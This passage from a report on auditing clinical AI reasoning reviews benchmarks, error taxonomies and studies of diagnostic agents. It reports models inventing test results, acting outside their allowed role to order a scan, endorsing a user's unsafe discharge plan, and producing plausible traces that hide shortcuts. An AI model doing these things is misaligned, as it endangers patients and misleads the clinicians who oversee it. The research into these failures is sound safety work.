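A doctor might defend the twelve yes verdicts, since stopping this medicine is a common trigger and the record supports it. The benchmark counts them as wrong because the question also covers whether anyone checked the other triggers that this patient's condition called for. By that wording, GPT-5.6 Sol's "no" is arguably defensible too, because nobody had checked the fluid. Seven agents ruled out the infection, which is indefensible on any reading of the question, so the list of prohibited actions is easier to defend here than the reference verdict.

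The case also shows a gap in defect-free accuracy. The three agents with the reference verdict get full credit despite their undocumented investigations, because they took no prohibited action. CliniCARE-Bench covers required actions in a separate process score. It adds up the weights of the required actions an agent performed, subtracts the weights of any prohibited actions it took, and divides by the total weight of the required actions. If the required actions are worth 10 points, an agent that earns 8 but loses 2 for a prohibited action gets (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 60%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 82.0% on this score and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 56.4%.

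### How far to trust these figures

Language models produced most of the reference verdicts. Three agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged every case with access to the full criteria, and the majority verdict became the reference. All three agreed on 556 cases, and two of the three agreed on 183. On the other 11, each agent gave a different verdict, and clinicians decided.

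Clinicians then reviewed a sample of cases and agreed with the reference verdict in all 46 where the three models had been unanimous and in 18 of the 24 where the models had split. If that 75% agreement rate holds for all 183 split cases, about 46 reference verdicts are wrong, or 6% of the benchmark. By the rule of three, the error rate among unanimous cases could also be as high as about 6.5%. GPT-5.5's half-point lead over Claude Opus 5 is therefore very weak evidence that it performs better.

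The clinicians worked from evidence the models had extracted and did not search the records themselves, so they would have had little chance of noticing a note that all three models had overlooked. Expert judgement also varied. Two clinicians who reviewed the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them.

GPT-5.5 helped to set the reference verdicts and graded the logs, and it also took the test and came first. Chatrath and colleagues had a panel of five model judges regrade the logs. The judges' overall scores were interchangeable, which makes strong favouritism unlikely, but they disagreed on 16% of the individual criteria, many of which were vaguely written.

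The rules can also penalise a valid route. In the kidney example, suppose a specialist's note from Wednesday afternoon lists all three creatinine values with their times. An agent that relied on the note would have good evidence but would fail a rule that required it to open the laboratory results. The risk is greater here because one set of rules has to cover 30 different patients. Tang and Wang reduce it by scoring each agent against the valid route that it completed best. They also drop measures that reward doing less, such as the share of retrieved facts that were relevant, which an agent could raise by retrieving fewer facts.

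Scale AI sells data and evaluation services, so it benefits if hospitals conclude that agents need careful testing, and it makes that argument to healthcare organisations in its blog post. The company has released its code, so researchers with access to MIMIC-IV can check the results. At least one other paper has adopted the approach. *READY or Not* (2026), which is about when organisations can rely on agents, counts a run as useful only if the verdict is correct and the process had no disqualifying defect.

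Every question in CliniCARE-Bench is about a completed hospital stay. An agent that is good at working out whether a patient's kidneys failed last year may still be bad at deciding what to do for a patient today.

### Agents that work up a patient

Researchers have also audited agents on diagnosis. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the MIMIC-IV records of 2,400 patients who had come to the emergency department with abdominal pain and had one of four conditions, such as appendicitis. A model started with the patient's history and had to request examinations, blood tests and scans until it was ready to give a diagnosis. The software recorded every request, and the researchers compared them with clinical guidelines.

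The guidelines recommend a physical examination, preferably as the first step. One model asked for it first in 97.1% of cases, another in 79.8% and a third in 53.1%. The models tried to use tools that didn't exist about once in every two to five patients. Their accuracy fell from 58.8–67.8% when they received all the information at once to 45.5–54.9% when they had to gather it themselves.

Those models were all based on Llama 2, a 2023 model, and larger current models do much better. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) repeats the comparison on new cases from the same database, covering 19 groups of diagnoses. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88.7% when given all the information and 87.9% when it had to gather the information itself. Very small models still do much worse when they have to gather it, and Qwen 3.5 2B fell from 82.0% to 51.3%.

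A clinical AI system can reach the right diagnosis and still make unsafe decisions along the way. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 cases in stages and showed each system only what clinicians could have known at the time. A model judge rated every decision for the harm it could cause, and doctors rated a sample to correct the judge's rates. In 96 cases from a Chinese heart department, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included a decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. In most of these failures, the system omitted an urgent action or settled on a diagnosis too early. For example, a system might correctly identify a heart attack by the end of the stay but fail to recommend an anti-clotting drug on the first day.

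The rate was 76.2% on 96 MIMIC-IV cases and 39.6% on 108 written cases from the ASCENT benchmark. Only four systems ran on those two sets, and the study's strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wasn't one of them, so the three rates aren't directly comparable. The rates also describe harm that acting on the advice could have caused, and the model judge and the clinicians disagreed most about harm. The judge knew each patient's final diagnosis, which could have biased its ratings. To limit this, Chen and colleagues told it to consider only the evidence available at each stage and not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence didn't yet support.

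All of these studies replay old records, so if an agent requests a test that the hospital never ran, there is no result to give it. The log records the request, but nobody can tell what the agent would have done with the result.

### Combining the best parts

Some agents divide the work among several models. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditing each model separately is enough, using Hager's patients. In the systems tested, one model requested tests, another marked each blood result as high, normal or low, and a third made the diagnosis. The researchers scored eight models on each task and combined the top scorers, using GPT-4o to request tests, GPT-4.1 to read results and Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the diagnosis.

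On 1,190 new cases, this combination was right 67.7% of the time. The best of the other divided systems scored 77.4%, and the best single model 75.6%. The combination beat only two of the 25 other divided systems.

A review of the steps showed where it went wrong:

| Failure | Combination of winners | Best divided system |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped gathering information too early | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Invented test results | 13.9% | 0.4% |

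When GPT-4o gathered the information and Gemini made the diagnosis, GPT-4o sometimes stopped before requesting an essential scan. Gemini then tried to order the scan itself, which the rules didn't allow, and made up a result. The best system used the same two models with their roles reversed.

Part of the problem was how Bedi and colleagues judged which model was best at requesting tests. They took the share of recommended test types that a model requested and divided it by the number of tests it ordered. A model that covers 60% of the recommended types with 6 tests scores 0.10, while one that covers 80% with 10 tests scores 0.08. The measure therefore favours a model that stops early, the fault that appeared in the combined system. Across all 34 systems in the study, the measure had almost no correlation with diagnostic accuracy (−0.06, where 0 means none).

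The models in this study are now old, and they passed information along in a fixed order and could not request more from each other. Newer agents may coordinate better. But GPT-4o's tendency to stop early did the most damage when another model had to rely on the incomplete information GPT-4o had gathered. A hospital that replaces one model inside an agent should therefore audit the whole agent again, even if the new model scores higher on its own task.

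## Which failures the audits find and miss

To judge what an audit might miss, an auditor needs a list of the ways clinical reasoning goes wrong. Several research teams have published such lists, which differ partly because the teams started from different material. *MedPRMBench* (2026) defines 14 types of error and inserts them into sound reasoning, while other teams collected errors that models made on their own.

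### A taxonomy built from wrong exam answers

In January 2025, OpenAI's o1 took the 1,273-question test from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and got 63 wrong. For *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) looked up each of those 63 questions in the commercial question bank it originally came from.

In 26 cases (41%), the question was faulty. Fourteen questions were missing a figure needed to answer them, and 12 were ambiguous and had since been corrected in the question bank. In one of the ambiguous questions, about a baby with a heart murmur, the listed answer was "22q11 deletion", a genetic disorder. The corrected version adds that the baby had muscle spasms, which distinguish this disorder from the effects of alcohol in pregnancy. A model that chose alcohol in the old version could have reasoned well and still been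 marked wrong.

Two reviewers sorted o1's explanations for the other 37 wrong answers by type of error. They then gave the same 37 questions to three more models.

| Type of error | Example | o1 | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudging which findings matter | Dwelling on a recent skin infection in a patient with signs of long-term disease in several organs | 11 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
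| Treatment decisions | Choosing griseofulvin for a fungal infection when guidelines prefer itraconazole | 11 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Starting heparin after a mini-stroke without imaging the blood vessels | 9 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Ethics and statistics | Confusing two kinds of bias in screening studies | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **37** | **22** | **19** | **23** |

Readers can't use the totals to rank the models, because the researchers picked questions that o1 had failed. The taxonomy also has no category for invented findings or for giving in to a user, probably because exam questions supply the facts and nobody argues with the answer. Its main limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it leaves out unsound reasoning that reached the right answer. They also didn't trace the 1,210 questions o1 got right, so the test may contain more than 26 faulty questions.

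The team also tried a correction on a small open-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into individual features, to find those active around words typical of reasoning. Strengthening these features raised accuracy on MedQA from 56.8% to 59.7%, and on a set of questions about research abstracts from 70.8% to 73.9%. A smaller gain on a third test could have been due to chance.

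The number of false claims per MedQA trace barely changed (2.61 before, 2.56 after), so this is another case of better answers without clearly better reasoning. The researchers didn't strengthen random features for comparison or test whether the correction fixed any particular type of error.

### Shortcuts and correct guesses

One of the 37 questions involved a transfusion reaction. Answering it meant recognising a deficiency of the antibody IgA, linking that to coeliac disease, and knowing that coeliac patients often lack certain vitamins. o3-mini instead wrote that only one option mentioned antibodies, and chose it. Grading the steps catches this shortcut because o3-mini wrote it down. If a model takes the same shortcut without writing it down, the auditor has to change the input to detect it, for example by rewording the options so that several mention antibodies.

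*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (2025) found that o1 and Gemini models did much worse than physicians on M-ARC, a test aimed at inflexible pattern matching. However, epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reported that o1 beat physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. Pattern matching may work well except in cases that don't fit the usual pattern.

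The faulty MedQA questions also show how a model can guess correctly. One asks what is wrong with a patient's heart based on a graph of pressure against volume, but the graph is missing. A model that picks one of the four options at random has a 25% chance of being right. Grading the explanation would expose the guess, because the model would have to invent any details about the graph's shape.

A program can catch some correct guesses without a clinician. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) asks models to judge the risk of bias in clinical trials, a task in which fixed rules turn the answers to several smaller questions into a verdict. The program applies the rules to the model's answers to those questions. If the result differs from the model's verdict, and the model's verdict is correct, the model was right for reasons it didn't state. This check works only in areas of medicine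 that have explicit rules.

### Invented and misread findings

*Knowledge Elicitation with Large Language Models for Interpretable Cancer Stage Identification* (2025) describes, in an error analysis of cancer staging, a model that treated 1.9 cm as more than 2 cm. In breast cancer, 2 cm is the boundary between stages T1 and T2, so this mistake could put a patient in the wrong stage. An auditor who checks each step against the record will usually find this kind of error.

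An action log is better for catching invented results, because an invented result has no matching record in the log. It can't reveal a misreading. If an agent misreads a tumour's size, the log still shows that it opened the right report.

### An omitted dangerous diagnosis

In another question that o1 failed, a 76-year-old man had lung cancer. He had smoked heavily, lost weight and become anaemic, but o1's explanation focused on his past exposure to asbestos. If everything it wrote about asbestos was true, a factual check would pass every step. To catch the omission, the marking key has to list cancer as a diagnosis the model must consider.

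Omissions are common when models list possible diagnoses. In the Mass General Brigham study of 21 models, every model failed to produce an appropriate list more than 80% of the time, Fierce Healthcare reports. Newer models generally did better across the whole study. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%, according to Mass General Brigham.

### Fixation on an early hypothesis

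*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* defines anchoring bias with the example of a patient with known epilepsy who collapses and whose heart tracing shows complete heart block. A model that diagnoses a seizure relies too heavily on the patient's history and ignores a life-threatening heart problem. An auditor can test for this bias by giving the model the history first and the heart tracing later, then checking whether the diagnosis changes.

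In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, and the models had to choose what information to request. The first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right in 323 runs, and in 212 of those (65.6%) the final diagnosis was still not fully right.

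That figure probably overstates fixation, because the last round required a more precise diagnosis. About half of the initially correct diagnoses also fell short of full marks by the end, mostly because the model named the right disease but not the exact subtype. Some models recovered well; Claude Opus 4.5, for example, corrected all six of its poor first diagnoses.

Real clinical notes give a model more chances to make errors than exam questions do. In *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) developed a taxonomy from 600 GPT-4 responses about breast and pancreatic cancer notes, then applied it to 822 responses about 24 prostate cancer patients. They read every response, including those with correct answers. GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of the responses (the paper's discussion section says 19.7%).

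The most common labels included confirmation bias, defined as using information without checking that it suits the question, and anchoring bias, defined as relying too heavily on one piece of information. Recommendations with reasoning errors departed from guidelines more often, and blinded clinicians rated them as worse for patients. Confirmation bias, anchoring and outright omissions were especially common among the potentially harmful recommendations. Some of the link between reasoning errors and guideline departures is unsurprising, since a recommendation that breaks a guideline will often contain a visible error.

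The psychological labels are analogies. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) points out that models' errors resemble human biases but come from statistical patterns in their training data.

Researchers can also write the bias into the question. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,273 exam questions in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* and found that the bias affected GPT-4 less than Llama 2 70B. Training a model to reason may not prevent these errors. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 with and without that training and found that it did not protect against bias.

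### Undue deference to a suggestion

*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) describes a request about a five-year-old with fever, sharp pain in the lower right abdomen and several other signs of appendicitis. The user told the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but went along with the plan, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

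To measure deference, the auditor runs the same case with and without a suggested answer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns without mentioning new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the wrong diagnosis was plausible, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the patient claimed to have a disease invented for the study, Gemma 3 27B agreed half the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

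An audit that counts only the cases where the model agrees with the patient misses much of the patient's influence on the diagnosis. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations where the patient suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, often to one the patient hadn't mentioned. Patients who expressed doubt without naming a disease also changed the models' diagnoses more often than most of those who named one. An auditor therefore needs control conversations in which the patient only disagrees or only asks a neutral question.

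### Dependence on age, sex or ethnicity

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retells 1,000 exam cases in different voices while keeping the clinical facts the same. When one dementia case was told in a clinician's voice, 8 of 11 models chose Pick's disease, which often changes personality and behaviour. When it was told in a voice that reflected the patient's culture, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. A model's explanation for either diagnosis might look reasonable on its own, so an auditor has to compare the responses to both versions.

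A model's answer can rightly depend on a patient's background, because age, sex and ancestry affect the risk of many diseases. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* cites a study in which GPT-4, asked to describe a case of sarcoidosis, made the patient Black 97% of the time. Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, but 97% is far too high. The marking key should list in advance which differences are justified.

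### Unjustified certainty

A model may summarise a radiologist's "possible pneumonia" as "pneumonia", which could lead the next doctor to treat an unconfirmed disease. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents and found that they often preserved fewer than half of such expressions of uncertainty. Graders will notice the change only if they compare the summary with the original.

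A model also needs to recognise when it doesn't know enough to answer, which researchers call metacognition. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes this from confidence in a diagnosis, because a model may express low confidence and still answer when it should have asked a question. An audit therefore has to record whether the model answered or asked a question, as well as how much confidence it expressed.

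Handler's team removed the correct option from 250 MedQA questions and told five models to abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an option 55% to 81% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate. In Afrasyab's similar test, which included "None of the other answers" as an option, Claude Opus 4.8 chose a wrong option in only 18% of cases. The models and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that models are much better at choosing "none of these" when it is listed than at abstaining when it isn't.

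A prompt encouraging caution reduced the average rate on MedQA from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29%, but it also got fewer of the unaltered questions right.

The same models also answered questions from patients and clinicians, and model judges scored the answers. When a question lacked important context but contained no sign of danger, the models answered too readily in 73% to 96% of cases, compared with 5% to 36% when the question suggested an emergency. An audit that tested only emergencies would therefore miss most of these failures.

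### Script concordance tests

The script concordance test from medical schools can also reveal unjustified certainty. Suppose a doctor suspects a lung clot in a patient who had a knee replacement ten days ago, then learns that the patient's D-dimer is high. The test-taker rates how this result changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

*Pain Management in Older Adults* explains that the answer key comes from the spread of answers given by a panel of experts, so there is no single right answer. If seven of ten experts choose 0, because surgery alone can raise D-dimer, and three choose +1, the usual scoring gives one full mark for 0, 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43 of a mark for +1, and nothing for +2.

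In 2025, McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten models. The best, o3, scored 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%, according to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not match senior residents or attending physicians. Models trained to reason chose the extreme answers too often, and often failed to recognise when new information should make no difference.

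PcMED Project suggests that training models to explain their thinking may make them less flexible. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, did find that o1-preview scored below GPT-4o. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest, so the training can't be the whole explanation. All of these models are now old.

### What reasoning audits miss

**Wrong or missing input data.** If a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, a model can reason correctly from the wrong patient's results, and a grader who works from the same record will pass every step. Models rarely flag such faults either. Of the 26 faulty MedQA questions, o1 and o3-mini flagged none and GPT-5.2 flagged only six. Liu, Liu and Wright found the faults by going back to the source. An auditor can likewise check a sample of patients' records against the original scans and laboratory reports.

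Audits can miss changes over time because each one describes one version of a system on one set of cases. Guidelines change, providers update their models, and the marking key goes out of date. For example, the question banks had corrected their ambiguous questions, but the copies in MedQA stayed the same, so researchers kept marking models against the old versions.

A test on complete, prepared cases would not reveal that a system fits poorly with clinical work. The headache assistant might give excellent advice ten minutes after the doctor has sent the patient home, or the doctor might paste in only half of the notes because copying all of them takes too long. To find these problems, someone has to watch the system in use.

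**Errors the auditor shares.** If a model judge makes the same error as the model it grades, it will mark the error as correct. *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians* found that models agreed with each other on 76.8% of questions but with physicians on only 57.9%. Physicians agreed with each other even less, at 55.9%, so the figures don't show who was right. They do suggest that using several model judges may not provide several independent checks. Clinicians can share errors too. In the 1980s, many cardiologists wrongly favored suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack.

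**Audits can miss plausible traces that hide the real cause.** In the blood-cancer study, 91% of the 1,008 reasoning traces assessed met a published standard for high-quality clinical reasoning, and a review found biases or process errors in only 8.8%. Yet the best of the 32 models had an overall accuracy of 68%. The abstract says reasoning scores "decorrelated" from accuracy, but the results report a fairly strong correlation across models (0.56). The scores therefore help rank models, even though nearly all traces meet the standard.

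Many of those traces probably contained sound reasoning about the information the model had requested. In the final round, however, the models requested only 26% of the available information. A grader who sees only the trace may not know what else the model could have asked for, which the action log would show. A trace can also leave out a hint that determined the answer, as happened in the tests with planted hints.

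The length of a reasoning trace isn't a reliable sign of error. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's longer traces often reflected uncertainty or justified a wrong conclusion, but Liu, Liu and Wright found no significant link between length and accuracy in their smaller model.

### False alarms

Audits also mark sound reasoning as wrong. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an agent's answers differed from the expert consensus in 115 of 469 cases, or 25%. Reviewers who read the agent's reasoning and sources judged that 33 of these, or 7% of all cases, were errors that would have changed how a doctor managed the patient. The other 82 included both minor mistakes and defensible answers, so an audit that counted every difference as a serious error would overstate the number of such errors more than threefold.

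Unusual reasoning is especially at risk of being misjudged when one clinician does the grading. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 patients by cardiovascular risk. Their agreement with the reference answers ranged from a kappa of 0.15, barely above chance, to 0.93. A script concordance test has a similar weakness, because a doctor who is right when the panel is wrong gets no marks.

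Model judges also raise false alarms. Three of them wrongly flagged 5% to 13% of the GPT-4 responses that Kenaston's annotators had considered sound. When a response contained an error, the judges gave it the right label less than half the time. As systems improve, false alarms make up a larger share of what a judge flags because there are fewer real errors.

An auditor can reduce false alarms by having a second clinician review each flagged step without seeing the first verdict, and by checking whether the supposed error would change the patient's care. Uncorrected false alarms can affect the model as well as its score, because a developer who trains it to avoid every flagged step could discourage valid but unusual reasoning.

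### Which audit detects which failure

No published study seems to have compared all these methods on the same failures, so the marks below are judgements based on separate studies. "Altering the input" includes editing images, changing facts, adding suggestions and revealing a case in stages. The table has no column for corrupting the trace because that method tests whether the reasoning affects the answer, not whether the reasoning is safe.

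| Failure | Altering the input | Grading written reasoning | Replaying an agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortcut use** | **Likely** if the auditor suspects the right cue. Swapping X-ray markers exposed the COVID-19 models. | **Possible.** o3-mini wrote its shortcut down, but a model can use one silently. | **Likely** for shortcuts on the prohibited list. CliniCARE-Bench found them behind up to one in five correct verdicts. |
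| **Invented or misread finding** | **Possible.** Removing the X-rays exposed invented descriptions, but not misreadings of real images. | **Likely** if the grader has the original data. Physicians found flawed image descriptions in 27% of GPT-4V's correct answers. | **Likely** for invented results, which match no retrieved record. **Unlikely** for misread ones. |
| **Omitted dangerous diagnosis** | **Possible.** Adding a warning sign should change the advice, but the auditor has to choose the right sign. | **Likely** with a list of required steps. Without one, a model judge's scores barely matched the experts'. | **Likely** if the key lists the necessary tests. Logs showed agents ruling out an infection without the test for it. |
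| **Fixation on an early hypothesis** | **Likely** when the case comes in stages, as in Braitsch and colleagues' study. | **Possible.** Kenaston and colleagues found it by reading every response, but well-written traces can hide it. | **Possible.** A log shows that an agent stopped early, but not why. |
| **Undue deference** | **Likely.** Manoranjan and colleagues measured it by adding a patient's wrong belief. | **Unlikely** if the trace omits the suggestion. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never acknowledged a wrong hint. | **Unlikely.** A log shows that an agent opened a colleague's note, but not how much weight the note carried. |
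| **Dependence on age, sex or ethnicity** | **Likely** with enough matched pairs. Retelling one case changed most models' diagnosis. | **Unlikely** from single traces, because each can look reasonable alone. | **Possible.** Logs could show that some groups get fewer checks, but this is untested. |
| **Unjustified certainty** | **Likely.** Removing the correct option exposed it in all five models that Handler and colleagues tested. | **Possible.** Du and colleagues found it by comparing the text with its source. | **Likely** if the key includes unsettled cases. Agents gave firm verdicts on 21% to 55% of them. |
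| **Correct guess** | **Possible.** Models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images, but some of those answers were legitimate. | **Likely** if the explanation shows the flaw. Physicians found flaws in 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers. | **Possible.** Defect-free accuracy catches prohibited shortcuts, but three agents got full credit without taking any required action. |
| **Wrong or missing input data** | **Unlikely.** The altered case keeps the original fault. | **Unlikely** unless the grader returns to the source, as Liu, Liu and Wright did. | **Possible** for missing data, which can show up as an empty search. **Unlikely** for wrong data. |

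## Who could carry out the audits

An auditor needs access to full reasoning traces, which the main providers keep to themselves. It also needs clinicians who treat the condition to write the marking key, and engineers to run the altered cases. It has to be free to report a bad result, and somebody has to be able to act on that result. No type of organisation is strong on all of these. The ratings below are judgements, and individual organisations will differ.

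| Candidate | Access to the reasoning | Clinical skill | Technical skill | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Best | Hires it | High | None for its own product | Can change or withdraw the system |
| **Hospital** | Logs, patient records and visible answers | High | High at a few large centres | Partial, since it chose the system | Can stop using the system |
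| **Independent laboratory** | Whatever the developer grants | Hires it | High | Depends on who pays | None |
| **Accreditation body** | Mostly policies and documents | Moderate | Moderate | Partial, since applicants pay it | Can refuse its seal |
| **Regulator** | Can demand it for medical devices | Moderate | Moderate | High | Can keep a device off the market |
| **Academic group** | Open-weight models and visible answers | High | High | Usually high | None beyond publishing |
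| **Patient panel** | Demonstrations and sample outputs | Experience of illness and care | Low | High | Advises only |

### Who has examined reasoning so far

Developers often have less of an advantage in access than it seems, because one company makes the model and another builds the clinical product on it. A firm that builds a clinical assistant on a hosted model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI normally gets the same summaries of the model's reasoning as any other customer, so it can't read the full reasoning of its own product.

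The companies that can read a model's reasoning sometimes publish unflattering results, as OpenAI did about the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra. But a company that audits itself decides which tests to run and which results to release.

Universities have done most of the published work on the reasoning of clinical AI, including the audits of COVID-19 detectors and skin classifiers and the Glasgow study of distillation. But developers can refuse to share a model with them, as some did with the skin-classifier team. Academics also choose subjects that interest them, and nobody can require them to repeat an audit when the product changes.

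Among private evaluators, Scale AI examined process directly by checking 16 agents' logs for prohibited shortcuts. The work was a public benchmark on old records, not a test of a product a hospital was about to buy. Mayo Clinic's Platform_Validate service is closer to what a buyer needs because it runs a developer's model on data the developer hasn't seen. It reports accuracy and differences between groups of patients but does not grade reasoning.

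The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US non-profit whose members include health systems and technology companies, hoped to build a network of independent testing laboratories. Several of its leaders set out the idea in the journal *JAMA* in 2023. Some Republican members of Congress objected that large companies and hospitals with their own AI products could end up judging competitors. CHAI has also produced a model card, a standard form on which developers describe a system's intended use, training data, performance and known risks. A completed card helps an auditor plan an audit, but it is the developer's own account and does not include any grading of the system's reasoning.

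Some hospitals can evaluate models' reasoning themselves. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, for example, scored models' lists of possible diagnoses as well as their final answers. Few hospitals have a research department like that. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias. Since about four in ten had not checked accuracy locally, it seems unrealistic to expect most of them to grade reasoning traces.

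### What accreditation covers

URAC, a US organisation that accredits healthcare companies, runs an AI accreditation programme with separate tracks for developers and users. It wrote the standards with input from 25 organisations. The developer track covers transparency, performance and oversight, and the user track covers accountability, training and responsible use. According to HIT Consultant's *URAC Issues First Health Care AI Accreditations to Establish Industry Benchmarks*, the first three recipients were Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, and the assessment covers how an organisation manages AI in its daily work.

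URAC states on its own page that accreditation confirms conformity with its process and governance standards and does not certify a system's safety or effectiveness. A buyer could easily read more into it. In Fierce Healthcare's *URAC starts AI accreditation for users and developers of health AI*, a supporter of the programme calls it a "gold star" showing that someone independent has audited behind the scenes. An accredited company could have a committee, a risk register and a monitoring plan, and still sell an assistant that reasons as if every patient with a brain bleed has a stiff neck.

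Inspectors of medical device companies can miss fraud when they check management but not the product. From 1997 the German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspections it knew were coming. The fraud lasted until French regulators acted in 2010. Most AI developers presumably don't lie to their inspectors as PIP did, but even PIP's inspectors would have had a better chance of finding the silicone if they had opened an implant.

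The Joint Commission, which accredits or certifies more than 22,000 US healthcare organisations, could have more influence than URAC because so many hospitals already depend on it. In September 2025 it published voluntary guidance with CHAI on the responsible use of AI, and the two organisations planned a voluntary certification to follow. The guidance has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training. None of them is an examination of how a system reasons. The safety reports could still be valuable to auditors, since an error that seems isolated at one hospital may be common across many.

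### What patients can review

Stanford Health Care's Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI includes patients in its review of AI tools before staff start using them. *Patients Are Auditing Hospital AI Tools* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the patients' concerns centre on communication and trust. For example, they worry that an automated summary will leave out an important personal detail, or that a doctor will look at a screen instead of at them. Yesil, a physician who writes about health AI, also points out that this kind of review is slow and can't keep up with software updates.

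This reviews how the tool affects care rather than how it reasons, so "auditing" in the title is too strong a word. Patients could, however, help with one part of a reasoning audit, the marking key. They know things about their own illness that a key written by doctors may omit, such as which side effect made them stop taking a drug. A panel of patients could review the key before the auditor locks it, and wouldn't need to repeat the review with every software update.

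### Whether the treating clinician can be the auditor

Hospitals that use clinical AI already have people who read its advice and can overrule it. If the doctor treating the patient could reliably spot bad reasoning in that advice, a separate audit would add much less.

Jabbour and colleagues tested something close to this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. For some patients, they also saw an AI model's prediction. Half the clinicians saw only the prediction, and the others also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that influenced it.

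Some of the models were deliberately biased. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. A clinician who studied the heat map had the information needed to reject the prediction.

| What the clinician saw | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
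| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered clinicians' performance by eleven points. Adding heat maps reduced that loss by only about two points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians still did much worse with a biased model and an explanation than with no model at all.

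Heat maps are hard to read, and the clinicians were answering an online survey about imaginary patients, so the result may not apply to written reasoning on a ward. A small trial from 2025 suggests that the problem isn't confined to heat maps. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group got the advice unaltered, while the other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

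The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't test whether faulty advice was worse than none. But trained physicians who were free to ignore the written advice often failed to catch its errors.

Explanations can also increase trust without improving decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) found that adding explanations to an AI's diagnoses increased dermatologists' confidence in their own decisions and their trust in the AI, but did not make them more accurate than they were with the AI's diagnoses alone.

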